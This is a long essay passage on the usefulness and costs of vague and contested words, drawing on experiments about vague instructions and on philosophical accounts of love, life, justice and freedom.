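Other writers argue that vague words suit a blurry world, or our blurry perception of it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann said that no description with an exact number of raindrops would match his experience of rain. Lanius replies that what Waismann sees is still clearly rain. Whether a word has borderline cases is separate from whether the things it describes have blurry edges. The Zugspitze, for example, has no exact point where it begins, but it is a clear case of a mountain.

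Lanius accepts only the tenth argument, that vagueness helps people manipulate others with slippery slopes. This helps the speaker but doesn't improve communication. For example, a speaker who dislikes criticism can call it a restriction of free speech, then move by small steps from criticism to taboos to laws. Because there is no clear boundary between these steps, the audience has no obvious place to object.

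Lanius does not discuss "around 40", where the vagueness itself does produce the benefit. If the listener knew that *t* was 30, "around 40" would just mean "between 10 and 70", and they would consider every number in that range equally likely. Because they don't know *t*, they consider 40 the most likely number.

### Do people understand vague instructions faster?

Vague words might also be useful because they are easier to process. Matt Green and Kees van Deemter tested this by showing people squares containing different numbers of dots and timing how quickly they followed an instruction to choose one.

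Green and van Deemter report three such experiments in *Vagueness as Cost Reduction* (2011). The first, with 25 participants and fewer than ten dots per square, compared instructions such as "Choose the square with seven dots" and "Choose the square with many dots". There was no overall difference, but exact instructions worked better when one of the squares had four dots or fewer, probably because people recognise such small numbers without counting.

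The second experiment used larger numbers and 20 participants. This time participants responded faster to vague instructions, averaging 930 milliseconds against 1,246 for exact ones, and made about half as many errors (4.5 per cent against 9.3). But the vague instructions used words like "few" and "many", while the exact ones used numerals, so it was unclear whether vagueness or the lack of a numeral made the difference. Also, with only two squares on the screen, "the square with many dots" could only mean the fuller one, so it wasn't vague in practice.

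To separate these possibilities, Green and van Deemter showed 30 people three squares at a time, containing for example 16, 25 and 34 dots. The square with 25 dots was then a borderline case for the vague instructions. They used four kinds of instruction:

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a numeral | "the square with 16 dots" | "a square with about 20 dots" |
| Without a numeral | "the square with the fewest dots" | "a square with few dots" |

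People took an average of 3,773 milliseconds to respond when the instruction contained a numeral and 1,911 when it didn't. Vagueness had no reliable effect on response times in either case.

In a fourth experiment, with 38 participants, every instruction contained a numeral. Green and van Deemter found that people were faster when they could compare the squares ("fewer than 20 dots") than when they had to match a number ("6 dots"). Vagueness again had no overall effect, but "far fewer than 20 dots" was slightly faster than "fewer than 20 dots", possibly because, when the squares contained 6, 15 and 24 dots, two fitted the exact instruction and only one clearly fitted the vague one.

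Their later chapter, *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness* (2019), adds further experiments and again attributes the apparent benefits of vagueness to these other influences. This is good evidence against the idea that vagueness itself makes instructions easier to follow. It is less relevant to "around 40", because the experimenters always knew the exact number of dots, so no instruction had to express uncertainty.

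### When interests conflict

Lipman assumes that the speaker and listener want the same thing. If they don't, unclear communication can help both of them by making lies less attractive. De Jaegher and van Rooij, in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, illustrate this with a variant of a game by the economist Joseph Farrell and a story adapted from the economists Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura. Juliet either loves Romeo or merely likes him, with equal probability. Romeo can treat her as a lover, treat her as a friend, or hedge. He wants to match his response to her feelings, and hedges if he has no information about them. Whatever she feels, Juliet most wants him to treat her as a lover and least wants him to hedge.

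If her messages always arrive intact, a Juliet who merely likes Romeo gains by claiming to love him, so he can't simply believe her. Unreliable messages can remove this incentive to lie. In one example, "I love you" arrives 45 per cent of the time and otherwise gets lost. "I like you" arrives intact 52 per cent of the time, reaches Romeo as "I love you" 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise gets lost. Romeo believes whatever he receives and hedges if he receives nothing. A Juliet who merely likes him then has an average payoff of −0.10 if she lies and −0.08 if she is honest, because a lie is more likely to get lost. So she tells the truth, and both she and Romeo do better on average than they would without any messages.

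The noise in this game doesn't look much like vagueness, because a lost letter isn't a borderline case of anything. De Jaegher and van Rooij say noisy signals are very difficult to connect with natural language. The arrangement also fails if Juliet can control how Romeo understands her, since she would then send a clear "I love you" every time. De Jaegher and van Rooij think it more plausible that vagueness helps when the listener only partly knows the speaker's context.

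Blume and Board have also modelled players with shared interests, where the listener doesn't know which words the speaker knows. If she calls a wall blue, he can't tell whether she would have said "turquoise" had she known the word. Lipman regards this as progress because the model doesn't rely on probabilities being hard to state. It shows how vagueness can arise between rational people who want to understand each other, but they would do at least as well if the listener knew the speaker's vocabulary.

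A vague message can sometimes serve a group better than a precise one because people interpret it differently. If a radio station reports that a bridge is "fairly busy", some drivers will avoid it and others won't, which may be better than everyone taking the same route. *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* (1991) describes an experiment in which people used vague messages more often when this benefited the group.

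### Contracts and unforeseen events

Contracts often contain phrases such as "with all due speed" or "appropriate care", even though lawyers could write a deadline or a list of precautions. Lipman suggests that the parties fear circumstances they can't yet imagine. A carrier who promises delivery within 48 hours breaks the contract if a flood closes the only road, but keeps it if he wastes the first 40 hours while the customer waits for urgent medicine. "With all due speed" is a more sensible standard in both cases, though the parties may later need a court to decide what speed was due. Economists have no plausible model of events that people can't imagine, so Lipman can't show that vague wording is the best response to them. The parties could instead name an arbitrator to settle whatever comes up, but the arbitrator would still need some standard, and "due speed" is an obvious candidate.

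Vagueness itself is therefore most useful when a speaker needs a short way to convey uncertainty, or when parties want to put off a decision until they know more. Toner's remark that the vagueness of "AGI-pilled" is more of a feature than a bug may fit the first case. Someone who calls a colleague AGI-pilled may not know which year the colleague has in mind, or how powerful a system, and can use the term to describe a rough expectation without claiming to know more. Her main claim about AGI requires only that vagueness does little harm when the borderline cases are few or unimportant, as at the airport.

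## Love and life: concepts learned from examples

"Love" and "life", the first two words on Toner's list, don't have a single scale, as "tall" does. A mother's love for a new baby and a couple's love after forty years together aren't different amounts of one measurable thing. Yet people rarely have trouble with either word, and they usually learn both from examples.

### Family resemblance

Wittgenstein's best-known example of a word without a definition is "game". Football has winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it has no opponent. Chess takes skill, while snakes and ladders takes only luck. Wittgenstein could find no feature that all games share and other activities lack. Instead, he found that overlapping similarities hold the concept together, like the resemblances in a family, where two sisters may have the same nose and one of them may walk like her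 brother.

Philosophers have since proposed definitions of "game", but nobody needed one to learn the word. A child hears people call chess, tennis and poker games, starts using the word, and finds that people understand her and don't correct her. Hampton's *Concepts and Natural Language* distinguishes this knowledge of which things a word applies to from knowledge of what those things are like (for example, that games are often competitive but mostly harmless). A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Speakers keep adjusting their usage to match other people's, which keeps a word's meaning fairly stable from year to year but never makes it the same for everyone.

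Nobody could have learned "AGI" this way in the early 2000s, because there were no AGI systems to point at. The only example of general intelligence was the human mind.

### Chairs, bookends and cucumbers

Some examples of a category are better than others. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, lists furniture from typical items, such as chairs and tables, to marginal ones, such as pictures and vases. It also describes a study in which people only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just rejected sponges. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch thought that categories balance two needs. Narrow categories let people predict more about each member, but Rosch points out in *Principles of Categorization* that distinguishing things has no benefit when the difference is irrelevant to the purpose at hand.

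McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, measured how much people disagree about marginal cases. They showed 30 Princeton students 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", asked whether the first belonged to the second, and repeated the questions about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed both times that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers the second time.

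*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) found that 17 per cent of all answers went against the majority and 12 per cent changed between the two sessions. Over 540 questions, the average student disagreed with the majority about 90 times and changed about 65 answers. In a later replication, the figures were 19 and 10 per cent.

People may judge a category by different criteria, or apply the same criterion more or less strictly. One person may think a sport needs competition, and so count chess but not hiking. Two others may think it needs physical effort, and disagree only about whether hiking takes enough. Psychologists had generally assumed that each person sticks to one criterion and varies only in how strictly they apply it. To test this, Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students about 132 items in six categories, twice, a month apart. At least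 one student changed their answer on every item except eight, which included trout, tennis and hammers. For each category, a statistical model grouped the students by the criterion that best explained their answers, and 73 per cent of them were in a different group the second time for at least one category.

The researchers had picked categories known to divide people, so the figure would probably be lower for a random sample of words. But it suggests that one speaker can have several meanings for a word and switch between them, even without disagreeing with anyone else.

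These experiments also make misunderstanding look more common than it is. They include many borderline items, and the students had no practical reason to decide whether bookends are furniture. If a couple asks a removal firm to take "the furniture", the movers may leave the bookends behind, but they will take the sofa.

### What philosophers say love is

A concept narrower than "furniture" or "fruit" might still have a strict definition. *The Concept of Love Viewed From a Prototype Perspective* (Fehr and Russell, 1991) tested this possibility in six studies of love. People could reliably rank kinds of love from better to poorer examples, with maternal love near the top and infatuation near the bottom. Psychologists had mostly studied romantic and passionate love, but *Prototype-Based Assessment of Laypeople's Views of Love* (Fehr, 1994) noted evidence that friendship and family love may be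 more prominent in most people's minds.

Philosophers have divided love into kinds since ancient Greece. *Eros* is passionate desire, usually sexual, and *philia* is affection for friends, relatives or even one's country. *Agape*, in the Christian tradition, is God's love for people, whether or not they deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* entry (2005) says that modern accounts of love between people tend to blur the distinction between *eros* and *philia*, and sorts those accounts into four groups.

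According to union accounts of love, lovers form a "we", or want to. Roger Scruton holds that love exists once the distinction between my interests and yours has disappeared. Critics reply that this would make self-sacrifice impossible. If a man gives up his career for his wife, and her interests are already his own, he hasn't sacrificed anything.

On robust concern accounts, the two people remain separate, and to love someone is to want what is good for them, for their own sake. David Velleman objects that we can love a troublesome relative without wanting to see or help him. Neera Badhwar points out that people go on loving the dead, whom nobody can benefit. Defenders reply that we still want to help the relative, but want more strongly to avoid him.

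Velleman thinks love is a way of valuing a person, in which we respond to the dignity everyone has by lowering our emotional defences. But if everyone has the same dignity, it is hard to see what justifies loving one person and not another. Irving Singer argues that love gives the beloved value instead of responding to value they already had, which seems to imply that it doesn't matter what the beloved is like. Neil Delaney describes the difficulty from the point of view of the person who is loved. People want their partners to go on loving them even if they become schmucks, but they don't want partners who would love a schmuck.

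The remaining accounts treat love as an emotion, or as a pattern of emotions that two people develop over time. The pattern view fits better with the fact that people who love each other can also be bored or furious. But its defenders must explain which patterns count as love, and why laughing at a partner's embarrassment is affectionate in one couple and cruel in another.

Most of these objections describe a case that readers already recognise. People who disagree about how to define love still agree that someone can love an uncle and dread his visits. A defender of robust concern could call this a deficient case of love, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, but could much less plausibly deny that it is love. Philosophers start from shared examples like this one and use them to test definitions.

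### Two ways of saying "I love you"

Suppose a woman says "I love you" to her son as he boards a train to start university. She may think of love as a bond that makes his life part of hers, while he thinks of it as caring about someone. The difference doesn't matter, because a mother's love for her son is a clear case under either definition, and he only needs to understand that she will miss him and that he can ring her if something goes wrong.

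Now suppose that Clara and Daniel, who have been together for six months, say "I love you" to each other. Clara means something like Robert Nozick's version of union, in which partners give up the right to make certain decisions alone. Daniel means that he is devoted to her and wants her to be happy. They get on well until a firm in another city offers Daniel a job, and he accepts it before telling her. Clara concludes that he never loved her. Daniel is baffled, because he meant what he said.

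What Clara and Daniel each meant by "love" had overlapped enough for six months of birthdays, illnesses and family dinners. Whether love includes a promise to decide things together first mattered when the job offer came. People arguing about justice often want to agree on the correct conception of it, but Clara and Daniel don't have to do that with love. Clara could have found out what she needed to know by asking, "Would you move without me?" But she had no reason to ask, since everything Daniel had done until then fitted her meaning as well as his.

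### Defining life

Clara and Daniel can decide between themselves what they mean by "love", but people are less inclined to think biologists can do this with natural categories. Hampton describes a study by Charles Kalish, who asked people to imagine two zoo visitors disagreeing about what kind of animal they were looking at. Participants were more likely to say there was a fact of the matter about biological kinds than about artefacts, though a substantial minority thought even biological classification could be a matter of opinion.

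There may be a fact about what life is, but nobody has found an uncontroversial definition. Cleland and Chyba (2002) note in *Defining 'Life'* that definitions based on metabolism struggle to exclude fire, which consumes fuel and oxygen and gives off waste. Thermodynamic definitions struggle to exclude crystals. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they have no metabolism of their own and can multiply only inside a cell. Bedau adds the case of lifelike computer programs. Some researchers consider them genuinely alive, while others ridicule the idea.

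Most biologists can ignore all this. *What Does "the RNA World" Mean to "the Origin of Life"?* calls it awkward that no biology textbook clearly defines life, but acknowledges how much the field has achieved without a definition. Vaccine makers call a weakened virus "live" if it can still multiply in the body and "inactivated" if it can't. This tells doctors what they need to know about the vaccine, whether or not viruses are alive. A doctor deciding whether a patient has died does need a criterion, but it only has to work for human beings.

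Scientists looking for life on other planets can't set the question aside so easily, because they have to decide what their instruments should detect. A panel that NASA assembled in 1994 suggested the best-known working definition, that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The chemist Steven Benner explains in *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk* that a "self-sustaining" system may need food, but not an intelligent keeper to provide it.

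Mules are an obvious difficulty for this definition, because they are sterile and so can't evolve by natural selection. Chodasewicz (2013) argues in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* that the objection fails. One answer is that a single rabbit can't evolve either, since evolution happens to populations over generations. *What Does "the RNA World" Mean to "the Origin of Life"?* therefore proposes one definition for a form of life and another for an individual living thing. Cleland and Chyba had already warned that such a division needs a better justification than protecting the definition.

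Cleland and Chyba think that any attempt to define life is premature, and compare it to defining water before chemists knew about molecules. People could have listed familiar properties, such as being wet, tasteless and good for quenching thirst, but different people would have chosen different properties, and some other liquid might have fitted the list. Chemists needed a theory of molecules to discover that water is H2O, and could not have learned this by arguing about which properties were essential. The theory also explained why ice and steam are the same substance as liquid water. Cleland and Chyba argue that biologists similarly need a general theory of living systems, and that discovering life with an independent origin would be one of the best ways to develop it.

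This argument depends on life being a natural kind, meaning a category set by nature, unlike "bachelor". Cleland and Chyba accept that life may not be one, in which case defining it will always be a choice about language. A theory could also split the category, as happened with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals.

Supporters of a working definition can agree with much of this. Benner says that scientists would revise the NASA definition instantly if they met a being made of pure energy, and that the definition doesn't allow for such beings now because scientists don't believe they could exist. On this view, the definition summarises current theory. The danger is that researchers will build instruments that can detect only the kind of life they expect.

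Scientists faced a version of this problem in 1976, when NASA's two Viking landers tested Martian soil for life. One experiment added nutrients to the soil and checked for gases that microbes would give off. The head of the biology team later wrote that, without the other instruments, scientists would almost certainly have taken the results as evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that the soil was lifeless. NASA hadn't designed that instrument to detect life, and Cleland and Chyba say it would apparently have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. They argue that it became a test for life by default, based on an unstated biochemical definition of life.

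A better definition alone wouldn't have settled the matter, since scientists also had a chemical explanation for the gases and didn't yet know how insensitive the second instrument was. The NASA definition would have been hard to apply, because a lander can't wait for Martian microbes to evolve.

### Loose words in the laboratory

Scientists often work with terms they haven't defined. Francis Crick thought molecular biology would have stalled in the 1950s if he and James Watson had worried about defining the gene, according to a *Nature* review that Norwood quotes in *The Virtue of Vagueness*.

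A loose term can also give different groups of researchers a shared problem. Brigandt's *How are biology concepts used and transformed* gives the example of "evolutionary novelty", which means a qualitatively new trait, such as the first fins of fish or the limbs that later evolved from them. A palaeontologist can work out from fossils when limbs appeared, while a developmental biologist studies how an embryo grows them. They can combine their results without agreeing on how different a trait must be to count as new, because limbs are a clear case for both. The benefit comes from sharing a topic, so an exact definition that both groups accepted would do no harm, but if they had to agree on one first, they might never start.

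Philosophers of science often emphasise such benefits, as Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa note in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. They argue that philosophical analysis can't clear up the ambiguity of "representation" in neuroscience without further experiments. Cleland and Chyba take a similar view of the concept of life.

The harm a loose term can do is easier to see in immunology, where researchers have long described the immune system as distinguishing "self" from "non-self". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* accepts that the idea is useful, but describes a field split into communities "barely conversant with each other", whose understanding of the self shapes how they understand immunity. Suppose one immunologist takes "self" to mean whatever carries the body's own genes, and another takes it to mean whatever the immune system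 tolerates. A foetus gets half its genes from its father, so the first immunologist wants to know why the mother's body doesn't reject it. The second counts the foetus as self because her body doesn't reject it, so calling it "self" can't explain why it isn't rejected.

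## Justice and freedom: one word, rival accounts

The two immunologists could avoid their confusion by using two terms, such as "genetic self" and "tolerated self". This rarely works for justice and freedom, the other two words on Toner's list. If an employer calls a wage just and a trade unionist calls it unjust, separate words won't satisfy them, because they will still disagree about whose standard should determine the wage.

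Suppose Ruth, Sam and Olga earn £240 by clearing a neighbour's garden. Ruth works for six hours, Sam for four and Olga for two. Olga needs £150 this week to repair her boiler, while the other two have no urgent expenses. They could divide the money by equality, desert or need:

| Standard | Ruth | Sam | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | £80 | £80 | £80 |
| Desert, measured in hours worked | £120 | £80 | £40 |
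| Need, with the rest split between the other two | £45 | £45 | £150 |

If they take £80 each, the split is just by the standard of equality, but it gives Ruth £40 too little by the standard of desert and Olga £70 too little by the standard of need.

All three standards have blurred edges. Sam may deserve more than his hours suggest if he dug out the tree stumps, and people may differ over whether anyone needs a boiler in June. But settling these details wouldn't end the disagreement. The figures in the table are exact to the pound, and Ruth can still prefer the second row and Olga the third. Both think the equal split is clearly unjust, Ruth because she did half the work and Olga because she has no heating, while Sam may think it clearly just. Neither Ruth nor Olga sees it as a borderline case of justice, the way a man of five feet eleven is a borderline case of "tall".

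A sharpening has to respect a word's clear cases, and these three people agree on only some of them. For example, none of them would think it just to give Sam all £240 because he is the tallest.

### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that some disputes about the proper use of a word are endless yet perfectly reasonable. In his example, two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera presumably agree about what "oils" means, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably disagree about what art is. Gallie thought that disputes of the second kind, whether about art, democracy, social justice or the Christian tradition, need not come from clashing tastes or confusion, though people tend to explain them that way.

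His model is an imaginary sport, something like skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. The sport has no points, judges or seasons, and the champions are the team that plays best. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody may acknowledge it as the "effective" champion. The other teams' supporters still call their own side the true champions and try to win converts.

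Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word expresses approval. People who call a team the champions, or a country democratic, credit it with an achievement.
2. The achievement is complex. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, since every throw also has some direction and height.
3. People can rank its parts differently. Democracy may mean mainly the majority's power to choose and remove governments, or every citizen's equal chance of reaching office, or continuous participation in political life.
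4. The achievement is open, meaning that it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Critics can't list in advance the new kinds of work that will deserve to count as art.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar, an original achievement whose authority they all accept. Many rival democratic movements, for example, claim inspiration from the French Revolution.
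7. It is plausible that competition between the sides preserves or develops the original achievement as well as possible. The fast team might never have become so fast if it hadn't been trying to win supporters from the accurate team.

"Tall" fails Gallie's first condition and has only one part to rank. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the conditions to medical education, where staff argue about "professionalism" with evidence and passion but rarely agree. Sharper definitions and better data wouldn't end such an argument.

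### Are they playing the same game?

Gallie himself raises the main objection, which is that the supporters may only imagine that all the teams are playing the same game. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, both can succeed, and their supporters have nothing to argue about. He accepts that the first five conditions can't rule this out, because people can meet all of them while confusing two concepts they should separate.

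He answers that the teams share a subject if they all learned the game by imitating the same earlier team, the exemplar, and their supporters accept that this was how to play. They disagree about which features of the exemplar's play mattered most and how to carry on from it.

The supporters can also give each other reasons, even though no rule will settle who is right. Suppose a wavering supporter of the accurate team watches a brilliant display by the fast team, realises that speed was more important to the original style than she had thought, and changes sides. The accurate team's loyal supporters don't follow her, but the display shakes them a little, and they expect their own team to respond. Gallie thinks people on several sides can recognise an argument's force even if it converts only a few of them. He concedes that logic can't explain why speed first appealed to one group and accuracy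 to another.

An exemplar is harder to find outside the imaginary sport. Gallie admits that art has several independent traditions, and he doesn't name an exemplar for social justice. He finds two main ideas of it, one based on merit and the other on co-operation to give everyone a decent life, and illustrates them with two of Jesus's parables. In the parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who made a profit with his money and punishes the one who buried it. In the parable of the vineyard, the owner pays men who worked for one hour the same as men who worked all day. Ruth would presumably prefer the first parable and Olga the second. But Gallie thinks any morality worthy of the name includes both ideas, and points out that parents encourage children to show what they can do on some occasions and to help the family on others.

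John Rawls offered a different account of what the parties share. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with different conceptions can agree on the concept, which is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. On this view, Ruth and Olga share a concept because both are trying to say which differences between the three workers should affect their pay.

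Ronald Dworkin used the same distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. If his daughter later convinces him that something he hadn't considered is unfair, he can say that his instruction covered it all along. He gave his children the concept of fairness and left them to work out the best conception. Dworkin read the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in the United States constitution the same way. On his reading, judges must ask which punishments are really cruel, not just which ones the drafters had in mind.

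One difficulty is that the shared concept may be very thin. A defender of hereditary rank can agree that society should make no arbitrary distinctions but claim that noble birth isn't arbitrary. Even a thin concept, though, limits what people can sensibly say. An aristocrat who accepts Rawls's formula has to explain to the farm worker why birth matters. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast similarly proposes that general terms and value words have a "core meaning", a lowest common denominator between speakers that rests mainly on their need to coordinate what they do.

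### Who is free to visit Glasgow?

Freedom seems less likely to be a single concept, since the best-known essay about it identifies two. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) mentions that historians have recorded more than two hundred senses of the word, and picks out two he considers central. Negative liberty concerns the area within which other people leave a person alone, and positive liberty concerns who or what controls that person's life. People can have more of one and less of the other, because a liberal-minded despot may interfere with his subjects less than a democracy does with its citizens.

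A person can also have negative liberty without positive liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. Nobody is stopping him from going another way, so he has negative liberty. But he is turning because he is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, and he may feel that the craving controls him.

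Berlin feared that rulers could abuse the positive idea of freedom. Once they identify someone's "real" self with reason, a class or the nation, they can coerce him against his actual wishes and claim to be making him free.

MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, replied that there is only one concept of freedom, and that every intelligible claim about a person's freedom has the same three parts:

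*x* is free from *y* to do or become *z*

Here *x* is a person, *y* is an obstacle and *z* is an action or a condition. Speakers often leave out a part when the context makes it obvious. "Free beer", for example, means that people (*x*) are free from the usual requirement to pay (*y*) and so can drink the beer (*z*). "Freedom from hunger" is more complicated because some people, such as dieters and hunger strikers, choose to be hungry. MacCallum takes the phrase to mean freedom from the economic and political conditions that prevent people from getting enough to eat.

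MacCallum argues that writers on freedom disagree about what a person is, what counts as an obstacle, and which actions or conditions matter. In the driver's case, somebody who identifies him with his considered judgement can treat the craving as an obstacle, whereas somebody who identifies him with all his desires can't. Negative and positive liberty can't be separated as "freedom from" and "freedom to", since every case involves both. Nor is one about obstacles and the other about missing resources, since a man in locked chains is both held by the chains and lacking a key.

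Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, gives a useful test case. A healthy woman wants to visit her sister in Glasgow but can't afford the train fare. MacCallum's formula produces at least three claims about her:

| Claim | True? |
|---|---|
| She is free from legal prohibitions to visit her sister | Yes |
| She is free from the conductor's interference to travel without a ticket | No |
| She is free from financial obstacles to visit her sister | No |

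People with very different views of freedom can accept all three answers. They disagree about what to say when somebody simply asks whether she is free to go.

Berlin held in 1958 that being unable to do something, such as jump ten feet in the air, is not in itself a lack of freedom. On this view, poverty makes people unfree only if other people's arrangements are responsible for it, so whether the woman is free depends on a theory of why she is poor. In a later passage that Cohen quotes, Berlin wrote that a man too poor to use his legal rights still has the liberty they confer, though it is worth nothing to him. Rawls similarly held that poverty affects the worth of liberty rather than liberty itself.

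Cohen thinks they are both wrong, even if freedom is just the absence of interference. If the woman boards the train without paying, the conductor will put her off. Paying the fare would remove that interference, which is what money is for. He also imagines two women who can't board a plane, one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. The airline blocks the second just as the state blocks the first, so he sees no reason to call only the first unfree.

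A critic could answer that the conductor is only protecting the railway's property, and so doesn't reduce any freedom the woman was entitled to. But this confuses two questions that MacCallum wanted to separate: whether something interferes with a person, and whether the interference is legitimate. By the critic's reasoning, a fairly convicted burglar would lose no freedom by going to prison. Cohen's argument therefore seems strong against anyone who defines freedom as non-interference. It doesn't refute people who define freedom in terms of rights, though they have to accept the odd result about the burglar.

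Now suppose the woman has the fare but can't stop playing a fruit machine in time to catch the train. Nobody is interfering with her, so she is free to go under Berlin's negative account. Someone who thinks of freedom as self-mastery would call her unfree.

MacCallum's formula also covers this case, with the compulsion to gamble as the obstacle. It fits less well with another idea that Quentin Skinner finds in Berlin's essay. Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* separates self-mastery, which still involves removing a constraint, from self-realisation, which means having become most fully oneself. A person could have no obstacles left, internal or external, and still not achieve self-realisation. If freedom is self-realisation itself and not the opportunity for it, that person isn't free, but it is hard to say what they would be unfree *from*. So there may be more than one concept of freedom,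 though MacCallum's formula fits most everyday disputes about poverty, prisons and laws well.

### Agreeing without a shared theory

The woman's case matters in politics because of an argument that Cohen attributes to the right. Its premises are that poverty is not a lack of freedom and that government's primary task is to protect freedom. Its conclusion is that relieving poverty is not part of that task. Cohen rejects the first premise. Berlin accepted it but rejected the second, because he thought governments must also protect people from poverty and ignorance.

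They could therefore support the same policies. Both men admired Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the American programme of welfare and public works in the 1930s. Berlin called it a compromise between individual liberty and economic security, while Cohen denied that its overall effect was to give up freedom for security. A government official who only needed to know whether to expand the programme could have got the same advice from either.

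The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how lawyers and judges agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. Suppose a faulty kettle burns a customer. One judge thinks that people who cause injuries owe their victims compensation, while another wants to discourage careless manufacturing. Both can order the company to pay because it knew about the fault, and neither has to accept the other's theory of justice.

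Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, points out that people who write constitutions often agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law" while disagreeing about what those phrases require. This lets them adopt a constitution and leave many of the details to later courts and parliaments. The disputes remain, and as MacCallum notes, it takes a political decision or a look at the history to say whether freedom of speech covers all speech, regardless of content or place.

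A listener can also tell from words like "unjust" and "unfree" what kind of complaint the speaker is making. If Olga says that her share of the gardening money is unfair, Ruth knows that "I worked three times as long as you" is a relevant reply and that "I'd like a new coat" is not. Berlin wanted to keep such complaints separate. He was willing to give up some freedom for equality, but he thought people should admit the loss and not redefine it as a gain in freedom. Cohen could agree and still think Berlin had misjudged which policies reduce freedom.

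Clear cases also help. Berlin admitted that nobody can measure freedom precisely, since there is no exact way to count a person's options or weigh their importance. But he thought there were good reasons to say that the average Swede of his day was a good deal freer than the average Romanian. We can see this without settling the three claims about the woman and her train fare, because Romania's communist government restricted its citizens' freedom under almost any account of the word.

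### Arguing about how to use a word

Some philosophers doubt that the parties to these disputes need a shared concept. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) begins with R. M. Hare's story about a missionary among cannibals. Both sides use "good" as a general term of praise, but the missionary applies it to gentle people and the cannibals to those who collect plenty of scalps. A dictionary based on what each side calls good would give the word two meanings, but the missionary and the cannibals still disagree, because they admire and encourage different ways of living.

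Plunkett and Sundell think many disputes are what they call metalinguistic negotiations. *Metalinguistic Negotiation* explains that the speakers in such a dispute are negotiating how to use a word, not asserting things that contradict each other. This may include choosing a concept or deciding where to draw the line for a vague term. In 1999, for example, the broadcaster ESPN included the racehorse Secretariat in a list of the twentieth century's greatest North American athletes, and some fans objected. Both sides knew that he was a horse and had won the Triple Crown. They disagreed about whether a horse should count as an athlete, and they cared because being on the list is an honour.

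Ruth may be doing something similar when she tells Olga that equal pay for unequal work "isn't just". She may be urging her friends to use "just" for rewards that match effort, knowing that they will then feel obliged to divide the money that way. If so, they are arguing about more than a word, because they will probably adopt whichever division they agree to call just.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two editors can negotiate whether "data" is singular without disagreeing about anything that matters morally. And Ruth and Olga would still want different things if they never used the word "just", which suggests that the negotiation depends on a deeper disagreement. This argument is consistent with Plunkett and Sundell's more modest claim, in *Varieties of Metalinguistic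 Negotiation*, that a genuine disagreement doesn't by itself prove that the speakers mean the same thing. Gallie's supporters may therefore have something to argue about even if they share no exemplar.

### When somebody has to decide

Courts, unlike friends arguing about justice, have to reach a verdict, yet lawmakers often use loose words. In 1917 the Supreme Court of Ohio upheld a law against driving faster than was "reasonable or proper" for the road and its traffic, rejecting a defendant's complaint that the wording was too vague. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has defended such standards because they make drivers think about the conditions. A fixed limit of 30 miles an hour would allow driving at 30 past a school in thick fog but penalise driving at 31 on an empty road.

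American courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Waldron (1994), in *Vagueness in law and language*, examines the problems of meaning that lawyers call vagueness. One is contestability, which differs from the problem with "reasonable" speeds. Drivers broadly agree that a reasonable speed depends on safety and on getting somewhere, and are unsure mainly about where the limit lies. Judges who apply a ban on "cruel" punishments may disagree about whether cruelty depends on the prisoner's pain, the insult to his dignity or the punishment being out of proportion to his crime. A single word can raise both problems. Durant, in *Seeing sense*, finds that general legal words such as "justice", "rights" and "authority" tend to be vague and contestable, and to have several meanings.

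Officials can have trouble using even an exact description. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that both his children were over 21. The officer called this too vague, because some employees' children could stay on the insurance policy until they turned 26. "Over 21" has a sharp boundary, but it was too general for the officer's purpose, and Soames only had to give his children's ages to resolve the problem.

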